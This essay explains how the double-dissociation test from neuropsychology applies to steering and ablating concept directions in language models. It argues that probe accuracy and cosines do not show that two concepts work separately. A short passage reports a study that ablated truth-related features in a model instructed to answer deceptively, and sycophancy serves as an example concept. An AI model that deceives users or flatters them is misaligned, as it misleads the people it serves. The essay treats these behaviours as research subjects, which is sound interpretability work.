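# Double dissociation as a test of whether social-concept directions in neural networks work separately

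## Double dissociation, and what steering and ablation do to a model

A double dissociation is a pattern of results from which neuropsychologists infer that two mental abilities are separable. One brain injury impairs performance on task X but not on task Y, and another injury, usually in a different patient, impairs performance on Y but not on X. If researchers have only one of these results, it is a single dissociation, which is much weaker evidence that the abilities are separable.

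Researchers have started to apply this test to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Many researchers think that concepts such as warmth or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) correspond to directions in the numbers the network computes along the way. A researcher can push those numbers along one direction (steering) or remove the direction (ablation), and see which behaviours change. As in neuropsychology, the test is whether intervening on one concept leaves the other unchanged, and vice versa.

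### Two patients with opposite losses

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber coined the term "double dissociation" in 1955. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) traces the idea to the physician Bouillaud, who held in 1825 that two activities are separate if each can break down without the other.

The textbook example of a double dissociation is a pair of patients from memory research. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both temporal lobes from a man known as H.M. *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) reported 14 years later that he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, which was a little low for a man of his intelligence but not severely impaired. However, he could not retain new information. In 1962 his IQ was 118, but he scored 64 on the matching memory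 scale. He made no progress in 215 attempts at a maze that comparable people master in fewer than 25.

Warrington and Shallice (1969), in *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory*, described K.F., a man with the opposite problem, who had fractured the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident. He could repeat one spoken number every time, but he got only 12 of 20 two-number strings right and one of 20 four-number strings. His long-term learning was normal. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.72 for his age group. He learned a list of ten words in seven trials, while healthy people took nine on average, and two months later he still recalled seven of the words.

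Much of the 1969 paper shows that the loss was one of short-term memory. To check that K.F. heard the numbers correctly, the experimenters asked him to tap whenever a particular number came up in a list of 20, and he caught every occurrence. They also let him point to printed digits instead of speaking, in case speech was the problem, and he did no better.

Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains that this pair of patients upset a theory most psychologists held in the 1960s, that new information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fits this theory if his surgery removed whatever else long-term storage needs and left short-term memory intact. But K.F.'s short-term memory was impaired, so the theory implied that new information should not reach his long-term memory, and yet he learned normally. Shallice later recalled telling Warrington, when she first suggested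 this reading of the case, that it was "theoretically impossible". Together the two patients moved opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words.

Psychologists still argue about cases like K.F.'s. Critics have said that such patients are too rare, or that they have subtle language problems that earlier studies missed. In response, Bormann, Seyboth and colleagues (2025) tested ten more patients in *A double dissociation between memory span and word processing among neurological patients*, and nine had poor spans but processed single words normally. A published reply disputed that this shows memory span is independent of long-term knowledge of words. Logie (2026), in *The status and interpretation of neuropsychological evidence*, countered that nobody had made the claim the reply disputed.

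### Why a single dissociation is weak

Without K.F., researchers would have had only H.M.'s case, in which long-term memory failed while short-term memory survived. The old one-route theory would have explained that case.

Task Y may survive an injury only because it is easier, or because it needs less of something that both tasks use. Shallice's example, which Davies quotes, is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder, so a weakened reading system fails on them first. The patient's difficulty therefore does not show that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words.

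Karl Lashley's experiments on rats illustrate the same point. Destroying more than 15 per cent of the cortex, in any part of it, seriously disturbed a rat's ability to run a complex maze, but rats could lose as much as 50 per cent and still run a simpler one. A researcher who looked only at rats with 30 per cent damage would see them struggle with the complex maze but still run the simpler one, and might wrongly conclude that the two mazes depend on different parts of the cortex.

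Damage to the temporal lobes impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight, and it may leave the same ability by touch intact. This could mean that the temporal lobes serve vision in particular, or that both abilities depend on them and sight is more fragile. To decide between these explanations, Teuber asked for evidence of a second injury, somewhere else in the brain, that impairs touch and spares sight. If sight is simply more fragile, damage to a common resource should never produce that pattern.

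The problem remains when researchers replace injuries with something more controlled, such as transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which an experimenter briefly disturbs a patch of a healthy brain with a magnetic coil. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* warns that here, too, one task may just be a less sensitive measure than the other.

The reverse case helps only if researchers compare the right scores. Bates and colleagues give an example of a misleading comparison between two patients with damage to the same resource. One has lost 25 per cent of it and the other 70 per cent. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the other barely changes until about 30 per cent of the resource is gone, then drops steeply. The mildly injured patient therefore does better on the second task than on the first, while the badly injured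 patient shows the opposite pattern. This looks like a double dissociation even though both tasks depend on the same resource.

The badly injured patient is worse at both tasks, so we should compare the patients with each other on one task at a time. In a double dissociation, patient A does better than patient B on task X, and patient B does better than patient A on task Y. Davies credits this stricter definition to Shallice. The pattern it requires can't occur if both tasks draw on a single resource and having more of it never makes performance worse, because the patient with more of it would do at least as well on both tasks.

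Even a strict double dissociation does not prove that two systems are separate, because a network without separate modules can sometimes produce the same pattern. Davies treats the conclusion that they are separate as an inference to the best explanation.

### What takes the place of an injury

Most current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on steering, describes how transformers process text. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result to the list. This running list is called the residual stream, and after the last layer the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. The list at one layer for one piece of text is called an activation, written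 here as h.

A list of several thousand numbers is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, so one can talk about directions in it. The usual way to find a direction for a concept is to collect texts that show the concept and texts that do not, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

This is the difference-in-means direction, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes as a widely used estimate. The 2023 paper used the difference in activations between only a single pair of opposite prompts, such as one about love and one about hate.

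Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product multiplies the vectors entry by entry and sums the results. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0.

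The cosine between two directions can be used to check whether a direction depends too much on the particular examples used to estimate it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of models whose answers sometimes derail, estimated a direction separately on two halves of its data. The two difference-in-means directions had a cosine of 0.82. Ridge regression, a more complex method, gave a cosine of 0.29 and was no better on average at telling the test items apart, so the simpler method was more reliable with that little data.

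A low cosine between the directions for two concepts is weak evidence at best that the concepts work separately, since later layers can feed both directions into the same computation. Testing whether they work separately requires an intervention, and the two basic ones are steering and ablation.

Activation steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

h' = h + αd

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away.

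Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With d scaled to length 1, the formula is:

h' = h − d(d·h)

Here d·h measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that much. As a two-dimensional example, let h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then d·h = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Steering with α = 2 gives (4.2, 2.6), which extends 4.6 along d, 2 more than before. Ablation gives (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with d is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. Ablation therefore removes the part of h along d and leaves the part perpendicular to d unchanged.

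Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, at least at the strength used, and ablation tests whether the model needs the direction to produce it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* ablated the fitted direction at every layer and compared the result with ablating a random direction. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but left the behaviour in place. Removing the fitted direction sharply reduced the derailing, though 9 derailed answers remained in one half and 5 in the other. The behaviour therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on that direction. The random control also shows that a change in wording alone is weak evidence that an intervention has affected its target.

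Ablation can also mean setting chosen units of the network to zero, which is closer to a literal lesion. Some researchers intervene on sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, by rebuilding each activation from only a few of them.

### The effect matrix

The clinical comparison can be laid out as a small table, with injuries down the side and tasks along the top. A bar chart in the 1968 report on H.M. compares him and two similar patients with K.M., who had lost the front of both frontal lobes. K.M. kept sorting cards by rules that no longer applied but made only one mistake in picking out faces he had just seen. H.M. sorted the cards well but did badly on the faces.

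For a model, the rows of the effect matrix are interventions, the columns are behaviours, and each cell holds the change from the unmodified model. The two diagonal cells are target effects, which are changes in the behaviour the intervention was aimed at. The other two are cross-effects.

Here is an invented example. A model agrees with a user's false claim on 50 per cent of test questions, and judges rate 50 per cent of its replies as warm. A researcher adds a sycophancy direction, records both rates, takes it out again and does the same with a warmth direction. The changes, in percentage points, are:

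| Intervention | Agreement with false claims | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy direction | +30 | +2 |
| Add warmth direction | +3 | +28 |

This matrix passes the double dissociation test. Across each row, the intervention has a large effect on its target and a cross-effect of roughly a tenth of that or less. Down the columns, the sycophancy direction changes agreement far more than the warmth direction does, while the warmth direction has the larger effect on warm replies. The column comparison answers the task-difficulty objection. The warmth rating changes by 28 points in the second row, so its small change in the first row can't be put down to a rating that hardly ever moves.

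Now suppose the numbers had been these:

| Intervention | Agreement with false claims | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Add sycophancy direction | +30 | +22 |
| Add warmth direction | +4 | +28 |

This example fails the test for double dissociation. The warmth direction changes warmth and hardly affects agreement, which is a single dissociation, but the sycophancy direction also changes warmth by 22 points, almost three quarters of its effect on agreement. The sycophancy direction may contain a good deal of warmth, or judges may find a reply warmer when it agrees with the user. Either way, nobody has shown that sycophancy can change while warmth stays the same. In the right-hand column, the two interventions differ by only 6 points, which could easily happen by chance with a couple of hundred test questions.

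There is no agreed cut-off for how small a cross-effect has to be. Clinicians can check whether a patient's score falls within the range of healthy people, but a model has no such population to compare it with. A reasonable substitute is to steer the model with random directions of the same length and measure how much the scores change.

### How a steered model differs from an injured patient

Davies lists among the field's working assumptions that brain damage may delete or impair a component but does not add a new one. Steering is not limited in this way, and many experiments use it to make a behaviour more frequent. For steering, "impaired" and "spared" therefore become "changed" and "unchanged", and an increase counts as much as a decrease.

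Unlike a neurologist, the researcher can also choose the steering strength, α. This is mostly an advantage, because one can test whether the pattern holds across a whole range of α. But Teuber suspected that any sizeable lesion has a specific effect that depends on its location and a general one that perhaps depends on its size. A large α can likewise have a general effect, degrading everything the model writes. And if the researcher steers one direction weakly and the other strongly, the comparison has the same problem as the example of the two patients with 25 and 70 per cent losses.

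Steering and ablation also give researchers a better baseline than neuropsychologists have. K.F. came to the hospital years after his accident, with a verbal IQ of 79, and nobody had tested his memory span before the accident. Psychologists did test H.M. before his surgery, but even that comparison is not clean, since his IQ rose from 104 to 112 afterwards, probably because he was having fewer seizures. Neuropsychologists get around this problem by assuming that all healthy minds share one basic layout, so that a patient's mind was once like everybody else's. Researchers don't need that assumption to study a steered model, because they can run the same prompts through the same network with and without the intervention, and stopping the intervention restores the original model. However, the result applies only to that model. Another model with different training may have a different layout,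 so researchers have to repeat the experiment to find out.

### Floor and ceiling effects

A ceiling effect can hide a cross-effect when a score is already near its maximum. The sycophancy direction from the failing matrix makes replies warmer, but if a model's replies are already warm 98 per cent of the time, adding the direction can raise warmth by at most 2 percentage points. A researcher who records a cross-effect of +1 or +2 may wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't affect warmth. Subtracting the direction might reveal the effect by lowering warmth to, say, 75 per cent. A floor effect causes the same problem when a score is at its minimum, because ablation cannot make a behaviour rarer if it never occurred.

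Patients' scores have the same problem. Bates and colleagues point out that healthy people get nearly everything right on many clinical tests, so researchers can learn almost nothing from their scores about how performance declines with damage. Bates and colleagues also excluded patients who had scored zero because they couldn't be tested, since those zeros cluster at the bottom of the scale and distort the statistics.

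With a model, researchers can easily fix this problem by picking test questions on which the unmodified model scores somewhere in the middle, and by steering in both directions.

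## Why being able to read two concepts separately does not show that they work separately

Researchers often look for separate concepts in a language model by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept from the model's activations. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) trained probes for how warm and how competent a user seems from a message to a chatbot. In social psychology, warmth means how friendly a person's intentions seem, and competence means how able the person seems to act on them.

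They studied three models, Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B, and had each model write the messages used to train its probes. They combined 131 warmth traits with 104 competence traits into descriptions such as "friendly and meticulous", and also used some descriptions with a single trait. Each model wrote ten messages per description, as if from a user who fit it, for a total of 274,830 messages per model. They then fed the messages back into the model, recorded the activations at every layer, and fitted one set of probes for warmth and another for competence.

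The best warmth probes reached F1 scores of about 75 to 90, and the best competence probes about 75 to 85. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a probe's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds.) At most layers, the probes beat a classifier based only on which words a message contained. The two sets of probes also gave different results on 2,000 real messages to chatbots, where their outputs had a weak negative correlation, between −0.12 and −0.27 depending on the model.

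Deas and McKeown conclude that their method can tell warmth and competence apart. The scores support that, but they don't show that the two concepts affect the model's behaviour separately, or that they affect it at all. Another of their experiments suggests that a model can fail to use information that a probe can read. They followed each message with the question "What is your impression of me?" and had the model choose between warm and cold. Llama-3.1 8B answered "warm" almost every time, so it matched the intended trait in only 51.67 per cent of cases, which is close to chance. When they asked about "the author of the following text" instead, it was right 80.77 per cent of the time on the same messages, so how much a message's warmth affected the answer depended on the question.

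They also used regressions to relate the probes' outputs to the model's replies. For Llama-3.1 8B, messages that scored low on competence got replies with more hedging (words that express uncertainty), while warmth made no significant difference. This looks like half of a double dissociation, but the simple averages in their appendix show the opposite pattern. Replies to messages classed as warm contained an average of 1.03 hedging terms, against 0.60 for cold ones. That difference was significant, and the one for competence was not. The regression used the probes' probabilities and adjusted for the other probe and for length, and the averages did neither. I would not put much weight on either result, because people who write warmly may also ask about different things. Isolating the effect of warmth requires changing it inside the model while keeping the message the same.

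### Identical activations, different effects

Researchers calculate probe accuracy and the angles between directions from activations alone, but whether two concepts work separately also depends on what later layers do with those activations. Two networks could therefore have identical activations, and so identical probe accuracy and angles, while the concepts affect behaviour in different ways.

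A network with two-dimensional activations is enough to prove this. Suppose the output on each task is w·h, where h is the activation and w is the task's readout weights. Steering along direction d with strength α adds αd to h, which changes the output by α(w·d), or by w·d at strength 1. If d has length 1, ablating it changes the output by −(w·d)(d·h), so neither steering nor ablation affects the task when w·d is 0.

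Let the directions for two concepts be d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0, 1). They are perpendicular, and a probe can read each concept perfectly from its own coordinate. If tasks X and Y both have the readout (1, 1), each direction has an effect of 1 on both tasks. If we keep the activations the same but change the readouts to (1, 0) for X and (0, 1) for Y, each direction affects only its own task. No probe could distinguish these two networks, because it would be trained on the same activations in both.

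The converse inference from angles also fails, because two directions can overlap a good deal and still show a perfect double dissociation. Let d1 = (1, 0) and d2 = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and let the readouts for tasks X and Y be w1 = (1, −0.75) and w2 = (0, 1.25). The effect of d2 on X is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, and the effect of d1 on Y is also 0, while d1 has an effect of 1 on X and d2 has an effect of 1 on Y.

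| Network | Cosine of d1 and d2 | d1 on X | d1 on Y | d2 on X | d2 on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions, same readout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perpendicular directions, different readouts | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlapping directions, different readouts | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the network with overlapping directions, even the sign of the cosine depends on whether a researcher compares probes or steering directions. The probes w1 and w2 read the first and second concepts, each without interference from the other. The cosine between these probes is −0.6, while the cosine between the steering directions is +0.6.

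Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of mathematical object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we describe the activations in new coordinates, replacing h with Ah for some invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av but a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w). The product w·v stays the same, so every effect does too. Cosines generally change, unless A only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space. If A has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), it turns the network with overlapping directions into the one with perpendicular directions and different readouts.

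The first two networks in the table have exactly the same angles in the same coordinates, but their effects differ. One could object that training produces one particular network and that the angles are facts about that network, but I think this misses the main problem. Yao and colleagues accept the point about training, but say that researchers must show that the angles are stable across training runs before claiming anything more general.

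In real networks, later layers do much more than take a weighted sum. For a small push, the gradient of the output with respect to the activation replaces w, and it varies from prompt to prompt. For a large push, this approximation can be inaccurate. These complications don't make it easier to infer effects from angles, and experiments on sycophancy have found directions that look separate but change the same behaviour.

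### What low and high cosines can mean

A cosine near 0 is unremarkable, because random directions in a model like Llama-3.1 8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, typically have cosines within about 0.016 of 0. In the network where both tasks have the readout (1, 1), the concepts don't interfere in the activations at all, yet they have the same effects on behaviour. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026), an essay on high-dimensional spaces, takes near-orthogonality to mean that a space can hold a huge number of independent concepts "without mutual interference". That may be right about storage, but it doesn't show that the concepts affect behaviour separately.

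A high cosine between two concepts' directions may reflect the examples that a researcher used. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) found very similar directions for "high cheekbones", "smiling" and "mouth slightly open" in photographs of faces, because these features often occur together. Its method adds a penalty that pushes the directions apart, but too strong a penalty will probably produce random perpendicular directions that no longer track their concepts. So a researcher can lower the cosines as much as they like without learning anything about how the network works.

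Correlations between concepts and outputs are no more reliable. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that a readout can be perpendicular to a concept's direction while the output still depends statistically on the concept. Suppose that in the network with perpendicular directions and different readouts, the two concepts tend to appear in the same messages. A regression on real messages would then show the output on task X rising with the second concept, even though adding d2 never changes X.

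### From better probes to interventions

Early critics of probing worried that a high score might reflect the probe rather than the model. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs, for example, might memorise that "walk" is usually a verb. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this. Every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scored 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the control, its high score would tell us little about the model.

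They found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as small neural networks but were more selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task always gives a word like "love" the same label, although it can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. Researchers still use versions of the control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying an activation from a chain of reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers beat it.

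Selectivity addresses whether a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading information from the model, but a model might also contain information that it never uses. Ravichander and colleagues tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by comparing models whose task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. For this comparison, they trained the word vectors from scratch so that the vectors would not already contain the information from earlier training. Probes read the property about equally well in both kinds of model.

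In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied the same reasoning as in ablation. They removed a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how this affected its word predictions. How well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much removing it affected the predictions.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects a model's answer. It studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the parts of the activation that corresponded to the objects affected the answer, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes could read the count from those parts accurately, but the parts no longer affected the answer. A researcher who used probe accuracy to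 choose where to intervene would have picked the wrong layers.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison I have seen, in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They took a probe for whether a statement is true and applied it to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They split the activations into 16,384 sparse autoencoder features and ranked them by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. That is well above the 0.61 expected by chance, but the probe and the model still mostly relied on different features.

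Next they ablated features and counted how many answers flipped between true and false:

| Features ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% with 16 features, 27% with 54 |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model gave valid answers throughout, so the flips were not a sign of general damage. Ablating the features that ranked highly only for the probe changed the probe's own reading more than ablating the shared features did.

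I think this result is good evidence that alignment with a probe is a poor guide to effects on behaviour, but the size of the gap is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so ablating them was likely to flip more answers. When they ranked features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 per cent against 8.5 per cent. In one sample, 86 of 90 flips went from true to false, so the ablation pushed the model towards saying "false" and did not make it more honest.

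If a feature aligns closely with the probe but is rarely active, ablating it removes almost nothing. When they selected features by activity as well as alignment, the share of flipped answers rose from 6.1 to 17.6 per cent.

Interventions can be uninformative too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that read the truth perfectly, but steering two versions of a model along the probe's direction at small doses had no effect. One version gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials against a rival at any of those doses. It had given none before steering either, so its result may only be a floor effect.

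*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, distinguishes three claims people make when they say a network represents something. Weak decodability means a probe works on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Strong decodability means the probe still works when researchers deliberately change the relevant part of the input. Steerability means editing the signal changes what the model does. The F1 scores for warmth and competence are evidence of weak decodability, because they come from held-out messages that the same model wrote from the same lists of traits as the training messages.

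### Perfectly separable language and arithmetic

Reading perfect probe accuracy as evidence of separate abilities can lead to strange conclusions. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, compared activations for ordinary text with activations for simple equations, some of them spelled out in words. A linear classifier separated the two with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers. They tentatively suggest that this resembles the separation of language and arithmetic in the human brain.

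However, the classifier could also separate equations in digits from equations in words with 100 per cent accuracy. By the same reasoning, a model would have separate abilities for "3*1-2" and "three times one minus two". When Kisako and colleagues gave the original classifier school maths problems written as stories, it placed all of them on the language side at every layer, although solving them takes arithmetic. The classifier may be detecting the format of the text more than the ability the model needs to process it. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that interventions which harm only language or only a specific reasoning ability would be stronger evidence.

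### The best case for geometry

Angles do carry information about effects if we know the readout, and in a language model we know it for the last step. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, developed this case. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it has a vector γ(y) for every word y in its vocabulary. The probability of the next word is:

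P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). The difference between the two word vectors corresponds to w in the toy networks. If we add a vector perpendicular to this difference to λ(x), the odds do not change.

Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary freely. Language and gender qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French with male or female. Changes from English to French and from English to Russian do not qualify, because a word can't undergo both. They define the steering direction for a concept using pairs of contexts that differ in that concept but in no concept separable from it, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They then prove that adding this direction changes the odds for its own concept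 but not for any separable concept.

Ordinary angles between the word vectors don't have this meaning. One could replace every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), and all the probabilities would stay the same. Training depends on the vectors only through those probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer one set of angles over another. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a causal inner product, which they define as one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. The version they use for two concept directions u and v is:

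⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary, which measures how their entries vary together. With this inner product, the direction used to read a concept is also the direction used to steer it.

This depends on several assumptions. Researchers must decide in advance which concepts can vary freely, and the inner product makes those concepts perpendicular by definition. The formula also assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the readings for two separable concepts are uncorrelated. The theory still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 because they had no principle for choosing. They also assume that the word the model produces is enough to determine the value of a concept.

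An ordinary cosine between a warmth probe and a competence probe meets few of these conditions. It uses the standard dot product, and the probes usually read from middle layers, where nobody knows the readout. A fitted probe also picks up whatever accompanies its concept. In an example from Park and colleagues, French text is disproportionately about men, so a probe for French would learn to detect men too. The right pairs of examples would be hard to build for social concepts. Replacing "king" with "queen" changes little besides gender, but I can't think of a one-word change that makes a message warmer and affects nothing else.

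Even where the causal inner product applies, it is unclear how much it reveals. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, argues that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, including where they should not. Rescaling a high-dimensional space by its covariance can produce them by itself.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) take this warning into account in *When Language Representations Interact*. They applied the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models. Most contrasts that did not share a language were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers looked at the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. This suggests that the angles contain some real information. However, adding the directions to the activations gave only limited control over the generated text, although it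 could shift the odds of particular words.

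## A lesioned reading network that showed a double dissociation without separate modules

Probe scores and angles cannot show whether two concepts work separately, so researchers have to intervene, but the results of an intervention can also be misleading. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, described a small artificial network that reads English words aloud. Damage in two different places produced a double dissociation between two kinds of word, although the network had no separate part for either kind.

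The network was built to explain deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People with the disorder make errors of meaning, such as reading "river" as "ocean", and nearly all read concrete words like "table" better than abstract words like "justice". Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of two patients. PW read 67 per cent of concrete words and 13 per cent of abstract ones. CAV, the only patient then known with the reverse pattern, read 36 per cent of concrete words and 55 per cent of abstract ones. The scores come from different studies, but they meet even Shallice's stricter definition of a double dissociation.

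Plaut and Shallice showed that the pattern can arise even when the meanings of concrete and abstract words are not kept in separate places. Shallice and Warrington had suggested in 1980 that the brain does keep them separate, which is the obvious explanation for the pattern.

### The network and its lesions

Plaut and Shallice chose 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact", "rope" and "role", or "flea" and "plea". They described the meanings with 98 binary features. Some features mostly suit concrete words ("has legs", "found on farms") and others mostly suit abstract ones ("relates to money", "involves change"). Concrete words have 18.2 features on average and abstract words 4.7. The whole result depends on this difference, which they assumed based on earlier theories that concrete words have richer meanings.

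The letters of a word switch on some of 32 input units. In the direct pathway, these feed 10 intermediate units, which feed 98 meaning units, one for each feature. Signals also loop several times between the meaning units and 10 clean-up units. Training shapes this loop so that it pulls a roughly correct pattern of features towards the exact meaning of a known word. A second network of similar design then turns the meaning into speech sounds. No connections run directly from letters to sounds, so every word has to pass through the meaning units.

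They trained the network with back-propagation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce errors in the output. By the end, it pronounced all 40 words correctly. Then they removed a random share of the connections at one site and tested the words again, using 50 different random lesions for each site and each size of lesion. These are some of the average scores:

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
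|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 10% from intermediate units to meaning units | 54.8% | 26.6% |
| 20% from meaning units to clean-up units | 78.9% | 78.8% |
| 70% from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |
| 70% from clean-up units to meaning units | 12.2% | 21.6% |

Lesions to the direct pathway gave concrete words a large advantage, as in PW. Lesions to the clean-up connections gave abstract words an advantage, as in CAV. This second advantage was smaller and appeared only when the lesions removed at least half of the clean-up connections.

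The crossing requires lesions of different sizes, but a single resource that helps with both kinds of word can't explain it. A network that has lost 20 per cent of its letter connections reads more concrete words but fewer abstract words than one that has lost 70 per cent of its connections to the clean-up units.

Both lesions greatly impair reading of both kinds of word, though. The letter lesion lowers performance by 47 points on concrete words and 75 on abstract words, while the clean-up lesion lowers it by 72 and 57. A steering experiment with cross-effects this large would fail the effect-matrix test, so the network gives more reason to doubt loose double dissociations than clean ones.

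### Why the pattern crosses

Plaut and Shallice's explanation is that the clean-up units help concrete words more. A concrete word switches on about 18 features, so the clean-up units can often correct the pattern of features if damage to the direct pathway leaves it slightly wrong. An abstract word switches on only four or five, so it gets less correction and depends more on the direct pathway. Damage to that pathway therefore affects abstract words more.

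Mild damage to the clean-up connections weakens the support for concrete words, but it also removes the little support that abstract words had, so both kinds of word are impaired about equally. Once most of these connections are gone, the network fails on most concrete words, but the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words by itself.

The activity of the clean-up units in the undamaged network fits this account. Each unit's activity runs from 0 to 1. Most units ended up near 0 or 1 for concrete words, which means they received strong signals, but tended to stay near 0.5 for abstract words. If abstract words rely more on the direct pathway, their activity patterns should also be better organised by meaning before the clean-up units act. Plaut and Shallice found instead that the patterns for concrete words were better organised throughout. A more direct test would be to train the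 network on abstract words with 18 features each. If the account is right, these words should behave like concrete words under both lesions.

The two pathways do different jobs, but both kinds of word need both pathways to some degree, so neither pathway is a module for one kind of word. Concrete words also go through the direct pathway, and the network failed on almost half of them when it lost 20 per cent of its letter connections. Abstract words also use the clean-up units, and the network failed on more than half of them after severe damage there. Someone who saw only the scores would probably infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, which *Commentary on Thomas* describes as the standard neuropsychological reading of such a result.

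### Random lesions at a single site

The scores in the table are averages over 50 lesions, but a neurologist sees only one lesion per patient. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined how much the effects of individual lesions of the same size vary in the same network. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) summarises his findings: damage to the letter connections mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words, but a random lesion at either site could do the reverse. Two patients with the same amount of damage to the same set of connections could therefore appear to show a double dissociation. Plaut concluded that this raises concerns about studies of single patients.

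Malharin and colleagues tried to reproduce the result in a simpler network, with no intermediate or clean-up units. Its letter units connect directly to its meaning units, which also connect to one another. They trained ten networks from different random starting points, copied each one ten times, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of either the connections from the letter units or those among the meaning units, giving 100 simulated patients for each site and lesion size. After damage to the letter connections, most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every lesion size some did worse on concrete words. After damage to the connections among the meaning units, almost all did worse on concrete words.

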